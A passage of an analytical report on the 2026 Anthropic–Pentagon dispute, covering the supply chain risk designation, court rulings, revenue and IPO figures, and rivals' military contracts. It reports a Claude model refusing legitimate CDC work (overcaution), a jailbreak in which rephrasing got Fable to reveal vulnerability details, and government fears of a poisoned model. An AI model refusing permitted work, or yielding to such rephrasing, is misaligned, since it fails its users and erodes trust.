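These two cases suggest that giving up a commitment may not end a boycott. They don't show that keeping it would have cost less, because nobody knows how customers would have reacted if either company had done that. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of the different conditions. Bud Light and Tesla both had close substitutes, visible products and little support from the other side, and any one of these might explain most of the difference.

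### What this means for AI companies

An individual can leave an AI chatbot almost as easily as a beer drinker can change brands, because rival chatbots do much the same work and opening an account takes a few minutes. A person with years of saved conversations and personal settings has more to lose, as Spotify's subscribers did. People mostly use chatbots in private, which should reduce the social pressure to switch. Some users left or joined AI services for political reasons in 2026, but those on free plans had little effect on revenue.

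Businesses find it harder to leave. A company that has built software on one model must adapt its instructions to another, test the results and perhaps renegotiate contracts. Its purchasing managers also spend their employer's money, so they are less free to act on their own political views. A company may still leave if staying endangers its other business, as some of the law firms' clients did when they feared for their federal contracts.

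An AI company's mix of customers limits how much a consumer boycott can cost it. If a company gets 20 percent of its revenue from individuals and loses 28 percent of that, the same proportion that Bud Light lost in the first three months of its boycott, its total revenue falls by 5.6 percent (0.2 × 28). If individuals supply 70 percent of revenue, the same boycott costs it 19.6 percent. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so it stands to lose less from a consumer boycott than a company that depends on personal subscriptions.

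Businesses could be a greater danger to an AI company than consumers are, because many people use a model through another company's software or cloud service. That company decides which models to offer, much as a retailer decides how much shelf space to give a beer. If a large software supplier replaced a controversial model, its customers would stop using the model whether or not they cared about the dispute. Retailers cut Bud Light's shelf space after its sales had fallen, but a software supplier worried about the government might drop a model before any customer had complained.

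Losses also depend on how long the controversy lasts. The controversy over Goya's chief executive lasted one news cycle, and the effect on sales ended soon afterward. Tesla's estimated losses kept growing as Musk remained in the news for years. An AI company in a long dispute with a president may be closer to Tesla, because each new order, lawsuit or insult reminds customers of the quarrel. Unlike Tesla, though, it may attract support from people who dislike the president, so whether it gains or loses sales will depend on whether they or the president's supporters buy more from it.

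## What the US government's actions cost Anthropic in 2026

The contract at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic's executives told a court that the government's other measures could cost it billions more. A judge suspended the broadest of those measures within a month, so nobody knows whether the executives were right.

### From contract to ban

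American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, said the relationship went well until late 2025. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and awarded it the two-year agreement in July 2025. Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. These terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

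Both restrictions were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon users asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael by email that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted department policy.

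On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude would have to be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei refused on 26 February.

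The next afternoon, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Over the following days, about a dozen agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, began cutting off Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work within hours of the posts.

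Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two procurement laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here". A day later, Bloomberg reported, he wrote on X that there was no active negotiation. The Pentagon explained the designation by saying it would not allow a supplier to "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of an important capability (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

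### How far the ban reached

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic went well beyond the law he first relied on, though Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* took it at face value that day. Section 3252 of the statutes governing the armed forces lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive information systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. It gives the Pentagon no power over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business.

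The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, advised contractors on 2 March that Hegseth's claimed ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic appeared to exceed the law, but that the Pentagon could enforce it informally. They could not rule out threats of a similar designation against companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. The government eventually conceded in court that the ban had no basis in statute. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and Judge Lin observed that the Pentagon could still enforce it by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it.

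Contractors' responses seem to have depended on how much they needed the Pentagon. Microsoft, which sells mostly to private customers, read the designation narrowly and kept working with Anthropic outside defence. Lockheed Martin, which earns most of its money from the US government, promised to follow Trump's and Hegseth's direction and look to other suppliers. According to O'Brien and Toropin, the company expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single language model. Palantir had more to lose because its Maven Smart System, which the military was using in Iran, ran partly on Claude. Bloomberg reported that the designation would end that arrangement.

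The table lists the measures that followed from Anthropic's refusal.

| Measure | What it barred | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Agencies blocked from carrying it out in March; ruled unlawful retaliation in August |
| Hegseth's post | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked in March; ruled unlawful in August |
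| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in sensitive Pentagon systems | Blocked in March; set aside in August |
| Section 4713 designation | Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Never suspended; upheld in September |

### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. In declarations supporting its case, Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in expected 2026 revenue were at risk and that the worst case would cost billions. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described a $15 million deal that a customer had paused and deals worth $80 million that had stalled because customers wanted the right to cancel.

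According to Judge Lin's ruling, Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers if all the measures took full effect. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had already replaced Claude with a rival's model on a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

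Anthropic made these estimates as a party to the lawsuit. The government did not rebut them and Lin accepted them, but neither amounts to an independent check. Trade associations for government contractors also told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their account is stronger evidence that Anthropic was harmed than of how much.

The figures also mix different kinds of loss. A paused deal may resume. A customer who wins the right to cancel may never use it, in which case Anthropic has lost some bargaining power but no revenue. The table compares each claim with Anthropic's annualised revenue in March and in May. It assumes $500 million for "hundreds of millions" and $3 billion for "billions", and spreads the Pentagon agreement evenly over two years.

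| Loss | Amount | Share of $20bn (March) | Share of $47bn (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, per year | $100 million | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Paused and stalled deals | $95 million | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Expected revenue at risk | $500 million | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Worst case | $3 billion | 15% | 6.4% |

Even the agreement may not have been a complete loss. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but government lawyers later argued in California that the government had not yet terminated any of Anthropic's federal contracts. Lin attributed the lack of terminations to her order suspending the measures.

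A loss of 15 percent would have hurt Anthropic but probably not ruined it, because the company was growing so fast. The greater danger was that private customers and investors would take the ban as a sign of worse to come.

Judges in Washington gave the claimed losses less weight. On 8 April they refused Anthropic's request to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Lin had suspended the broader measures by then, so the remaining risk was smaller.

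### Revenue after the ban

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to almost $20 billion in early March and about $47 billion in May. The government cited this growth as evidence that the designation had not harmed the company's reputation. Judge Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth the government cited came after she had suspended the measures on 26 March.

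Her order did not cover the section 4713 designation, which stayed in force throughout. Anthropic's growth therefore shows that a company can expand very quickly while it is excluded from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them. It shows little about the effect of Hegseth's wider ban, which lasted less than four weeks before the court halted it.

The growth also does not show that the narrower designation cost Anthropic little. If the dispute cost the company 10 percent of its sales, annualised revenue in May would otherwise have been about $52 billion, and it would have grown 3.7-fold since February instead of 3.4-fold. No forecaster could have said beforehand which of the two to expect, so Anthropic could have lost $5 billion a year without the loss being detectable in those figures.

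The loss could also have been close to zero. Fortune reported in May that Anthropic was renting a data centre from Elon Musk to cope with its growth. A company that is short of computing power loses little when a customer leaves, because it can sell the same capacity to another customer.

Some government demand also returned. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. But the Pentagon said that by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

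### The export controls of June

On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Presumably it could not identify foreign users quickly enough to keep serving Americans. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, describes media reports that trace the order to Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and also sells rival models. According to those reports, Amazon's researchers found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took this finding to the White House.

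The government apparently feared that foreign attackers would do the same. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and argued that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in any model built to write secure code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, pointed out that defenders lose a tool too when such models go offline. He also objected to the secrecy of the decision: "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this."

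It is doubtful that this happened because Anthropic kept the two usage restrictions. In February the Pentagon had complained that Anthropic limited Claude too much, whereas the June order was reportedly issued because users could get round the limits too easily. Hegseth welcomed the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic, but that does not show he helped bring it about. Still, a government on better terms with the company might have let it fix the flaw before imposing export controls.

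An order like this can cost far more than a cancelled contract. At its May rate, Anthropic was taking in about $129 million a day. If the two models had supplied a hypothetical quarter of that, switching them off would have cost up to $32 million a day, and the loss would have passed the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement on the fourth day. The loss would have been smaller if customers had moved to Anthropic's older models. The controls had evidently ended by October, when Anthropic warned investors that the controls might return.

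### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then win only if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

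The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and granted Anthropic security clearances. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. Trump's and Hegseth's posts attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only risk analysis behind the designation, gave as one reason that Anthropic had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

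Lin also examined the security argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that the government had given no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic.

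The designation failed on other grounds too. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read this as meaning covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The law also requires the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures, and she found no sign that it had. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. The government had also given the company no chance to respond before imposing the ban.

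Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by giving the order, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and she objected only to what it did beyond that.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which only that court can hear a challenge. The act is broader than section 3252 in that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

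Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. He cited the government requests that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked and the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

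The unpredictability argument is weaker than it seems, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models. The blocked requests are better evidence. The government's main example in California came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Lin discounted the episode because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. It still shows that Anthropic's safeguards can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work.

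The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its support of AI regulation.

The two courts thus disagree about why the government acted, as well as about what the law allows. The timing does not settle why. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety and kept the two restrictions for years without being penalised for either. The first fact supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the refusal was what mattered, and the second supports Lin's view that the publicity mattered. The ultimatum, the public refusal and the ban all came within four days. The language of the posts is stronger evidence for Lin's view, although the accusation in them that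 Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military could refer to its contract demands as easily as to its press statements.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

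The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, and Anthropic can still sell to other agencies and to contractors for their non-Pentagon business. But in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that none of its defence work depends on it.

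On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The act allows the Pentagon to delay notice in an urgent case, so part of the dispute is whether this case was urgent. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

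### What Anthropic told investors, and what they paid

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, lists political backlash as a continuing risk. Most of the losses it describes would come from regulators, staff and private customers rather than from federal contracts.

Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list everything that could go wrong without estimating how likely it is. Anthropic's warnings deserve more weight than most because several of the events they describe had already happened. The government had banned its products, restricted its newest models and opened a Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

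Investors still bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising about $81 billion for the company in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Anthropic had been valued at $965 billion in May and $380 billion in February.

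These valuations show that the dispute did not cripple Anthropic, but they could include a large discount for political risk. Suppose investors saw a 10 percent chance of another government order that would destroy 20 percent of the company's value. They would have paid 2 percent less for the shares (0.1 × 20), a discount of $30 billion on a company worth $1.5 trillion. Nobody could detect that discount in the offer price, even though it is 150 times the full value of the Pentagon agreement.

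Comparing the valuation with revenue does not show a discount either. Investors valued Anthropic at about 27 times its annualised revenue in February (380/14) and about 21 times in May (965/47). The fall might reflect political risk, but it might equally reflect that investors pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows and has less room to expand.

Trading since the sale has been too volatile to help measure what the government's actions cost Anthropic. The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December Fortune put them about 45 percent above that price, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. If the D.C. Circuit decides on the rehearing petition soon, its decision will be the first in that case since the shares began trading, but investors' reaction would have to be very large to stand out from the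 price swings of the first weeks.

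## Did new customers, staff and rivals' choices offset the penalty?

Anthropic gained a rush of new users after it refused the Pentagon's terms, but those users probably brought in too little money to cover the larger losses it claimed. Rivals took over nearly all of its classified military work within about seven months. It is less clear whether they will also supply AI for the two uses Anthropic refused, because most of their contract terms are secret.

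### The rush to Claude

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts on Friday 27 February, and some ChatGPT users deleted the app in protest. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent between Friday and Saturday, compared with an average daily change of 9 percent over the previous 30 days. From Saturday to the following Tuesday, uninstalls ran at three times their average for those 30 days. Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, so readers cannot tell how many people left.

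Claude's American downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, doubling in two days. Claude became the most popular iPhone app on Saturday and the most popular app across all American phones by Monday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. However, Appfigures put Saturday's rise at 88 percent and estimated that Claude passed ChatGPT in American downloads that day, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, while Sensor Tower put that on Monday.

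Daily use changed less than downloads. Claude's daily users in America rose about 27 percent between Thursday and Sunday. ChatGPT's fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday. Some of that drop was probably the usual weekend lull, because Lee puts ChatGPT's daily users only 2 percent below the previous Monday's level.

ChatGPT also had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by about 60 percent. A boycott too small to hurt OpenAI much could therefore help Anthropic a great deal.

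QuitGPT, a campaign to leave ChatGPT, first claimed 1.5 million participants and later 2.5 million. The larger figure includes people who had only pledged to leave or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3 percent of its 900 million weekly users.

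The dispute was not the only reason for Claude's rise. The data firm Sensor Tower ranked it 124th in Apple's American store on 28 January and 42nd by the time Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* reports that it stayed in the top ten from then on, though Sensor Tower's figures put it outside the top 20 on 22 February. Anthropic had also just made it easier to import saved information from another chatbot. Similarweb, another data firm, estimated that Claude's downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that the dispute might not explain all the increase.

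Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March. Later that week, Anthropic said that more than a million people were signing up each day, according to O'Brien and Toropin. These figures don't show how many stayed. Goya's extra sales disappeared within three weeks, and new Claude users could lose interest just as quickly.

A new user may not have left ChatGPT either. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, found that active users had used an average of 2.83 AI services in the previous six months. It also identified 14 people who had made Claude their main service, 11 of whom came from ChatGPT. This fits with Claude gaining users mainly from ChatGPT, but a sample of 14 is too small to estimate how many people switched.

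### What the new users were worth

Claude's revenue from in-app purchases on phones rose 28 percent on 27 February and 25 percent the next day, or 60 percent over the two days. Sensor Tower did not publish the dollar amount. The table gives a rough calculation of how much the new users would have had to spend to cover Anthropic's losses, assuming that a million people signed up each day for a week and that subscribers paid $20 a month for a year. It uses the loss figures from the previous section and treats each as an annual amount.

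| Loss to offset | Subscribers needed | Share of the seven million sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement: $100 million | 0.4 million | 6% |
| Expected revenue at risk: $500 million | 2.1 million | 30% |
| Worst case: $3 billion | 12.5 million | 179% |

Revenue from the new users could plausibly have replaced revenue from the Pentagon agreement. It is unlikely to have replaced $500 million, since most people use chatbots without paying, and it could not have covered the worst case even if all the new users had subscribed. The calculation also overstates the gain from the refusal, because some of the seven million would have signed up anyway.

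*Pathways to AGI* (2026) presents the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may be better aligned than critics assumed. Downloads are weak evidence for that, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Its annualised revenue rose by about $27 billion between early March and May. Producing that increase from consumers alone would have taken more than 112 million new subscriptions at $20 a month.

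Businesses must therefore account for most of the growth. Usama Fayyad of Northeastern University, quoted in Northeastern Global News' *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, had warned that the designation could cause "a huge cratering" of Anthropic's business sales until the dispute was resolved. The prediction was wrong, at least for total revenue. But companies may have bought Claude because it was good at writing software rather than because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon, and the refusal may have put off others who would otherwise have bought it.

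Because Anthropic was short of computing power that spring, it gained little from each new customer. Millions of new users on free plans may even have left less capacity for paying businesses.

A refusal attracts customers only if they hear about it, and the publicity can also provoke the government. Google avoided both effects when it left a Pentagon drone-swarm contest in February. It told the government that it lacked resources but, according to The Next Web, records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The Pentagon signed a classified agreement with Google two months later. Google had refused a single project, which is not equivalent to refusing a standard contract clause. Still, a company that refuses quietly can expect a smaller penalty and almost no new business.

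### Support from staff, former officials and investors

More than 600 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*. Others at rival companies backed Anthropic in court, and Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI over the same two concerns.

None of this measures an effect on hiring. Signing is much easier for an employee than changing jobs, and someone who leaves OpenAI may not join Anthropic. Conway and Boxell's study of corporate stances found no clear effect on the number of workers joining or leaving. AI researchers may care more than most workers about what their employer permits, but one prominent resignation is not enough to show that.

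Former defence and intelligence officials also objected to the government's treatment of Anthropic. Those who wrote to legislators included Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, and retired leaders of the Air Force, Army and Navy. They argued that the designation exists to keep out companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", and that using it on an American company for keeping safeguards was a "category error". Their support may have reassured customers who worried that Anthropic was a security risk, but it did not persuade the Pentagon to withdraw the designation, and the D.C. Circuit later upheld the narrower version.

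Investors kept putting money into Anthropic at rising valuations (see the previous section). By June, Roytburg reported, Amazon had committed up to $25 billion more. It had a strong reason to stay, because Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the latest quarter. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought that Anthropic was hurting itself most by fighting the government and that its future share price would suffer. Investors may have agreed with him and invested anyway because they expected Anthropic's growth to outweigh the damage.

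### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI maintained that it had accepted the Pentagon's business without giving up Anthropic's limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" that bar using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, as in "social credit" systems. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

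The contract language OpenAI published is looser than the list. The Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the permission Anthropic refused to give. The contract bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon could rewrite it.

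OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording does give the directive's date, January 2023, but it refers to several other rules only as "applicable", so it is hard to tell how many of the rules the contract keeps in their current form.

The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but left existing law to define what the ban covered. According to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. Amodei had made a similar complaint about the law to Michael.

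On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their deal a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Altman admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording closes much of the gap, but the word "deliberate" leaves it open to dispute whether the ban covers information on Americans that agencies collect while watching foreigners.

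OpenAI's better argument is that it can enforce its terms itself. It runs the models on cloud servers instead of installing them on weapons or other devices, operates its own filters and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. Anthropic had relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. If OpenAI's filters work as described, it may be able to enforce a weaker promise more reliably than Anthropic could enforce a stronger one. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see the filters at work or the whole contract.

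### Google and the other suppliers

Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon in late April for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly gives Google no "right to control or veto" what the government does, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google and OpenAI state the same red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted, but Google's contract does less to secure them.

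| | Anthropic's former contract | OpenAI, after 2 March | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance banned | Deliberate surveillance banned | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | Banned where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Control after delivery | No view of users' requests | Keeps control of its filters | Must adjust its filters on request |

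Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's did not. Bullock added that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

More than 600 Google employees tried to stop the agreement with an open letter to the chief executive, sent on the day Google signed, according to The Decoder. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that the number later reached about a thousand. In 2018, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let that contract expire. This time it told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. A former employee who resigned over Maven said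 that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that it added Oracle hours later. The list overstates the number of substitutes for Claude, because several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing. Warren said that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, and complained that the Pentagon had disclosed little about the terms beyond "lawful operational use".

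### How fully rivals replaced Claude

Replacing Claude took longer than the government had planned. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified information. Scientific American reported that each model makes different mistakes, so people who had learned to spot Claude's had to learn those of its replacement.

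The move off Anthropic then sped up. The Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows by mid-June, and in September Michael said about 90 percent of classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by 5 October, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). It had originally planned to finish by the end of August (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

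Michael said that military users of Palantir's Maven system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. As the official who pushed for the change, he had a strong incentive to praise the result. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's AI portal, which could not run custom agents or work inside an email inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence that Claude is better than its rivals.

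These figures seem to support the claim that a refusal changes nothing because a rival steps in. Project Maven supports it too. Palantir took over the work after Google left, and its Maven investment has since grown from a contract worth a few million dollars to $13 billion.

But the share of work that has moved off Claude doesn't measure the replaceability (r) of what Anthropic refused. Anthropic had refused only two uses and was willing to keep supplying the rest. Rivals could take over all of Claude's former work without supplying either of the refused uses, and r for those uses would then be 0.

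The relevant r depends mostly on the least restrictive capable supplier, because the Pentagon needs only one company to agree. OpenAI's surveillance ban therefore achieves little if Google or xAI will do the same work without an enforceable limit. On the reported terms, r for surveillance could be close to 1. It is probably lower for autonomous weapons at present. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. This technical obstacle may not last.

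The Pentagon has also said that it has no interest in either use. If that is true, the refusal prevented little harm in 2026, whatever rivals had agreed to. It would be more valuable later if a government changed its mind and the companies with suitable models had kept their limits.

### Whether rivals got better terms

The best evidence that Anthropic's refusal helped other companies is OpenAI's amendment of 2 March. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days of a backlash from users and employees, many of whom were comparing the company with Anthropic. The Pentagon had also just cut off the only model it could use for classified work, so it had reason to concede more to OpenAI than usual.

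That advantage did not last. By late April the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Google accepted weaker terms. Two contracts are too few to establish a trend, and Google may have asked for less. But the sequence is consistent with a refusal giving rivals bargaining power only until the customer finds alternatives.

The punishment may also have made later companies more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Nolan reports that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing and the rivals that had already signed. Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management at Northeastern, expected contract terms to become less negotiable. Warren cited a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

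Michael drew a different lesson, that the Pentagon had been mistaken to rely on one model because the company that made it might fall behind its rivals. That reason would apply even without a dispute over safety. In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Using several suppliers is sensible, but it also means that the next company to refuse will cause the Pentagon less trouble than Anthropic did, and will have less power to negotiate.

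Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms that it had denied to Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's refusal may have secured limits for its rivals that the company could not get for itself. Otherwise, Anthropic rejected much the same wording that OpenAI accepted, and the two companies differed mainly over how far to trust that wording.

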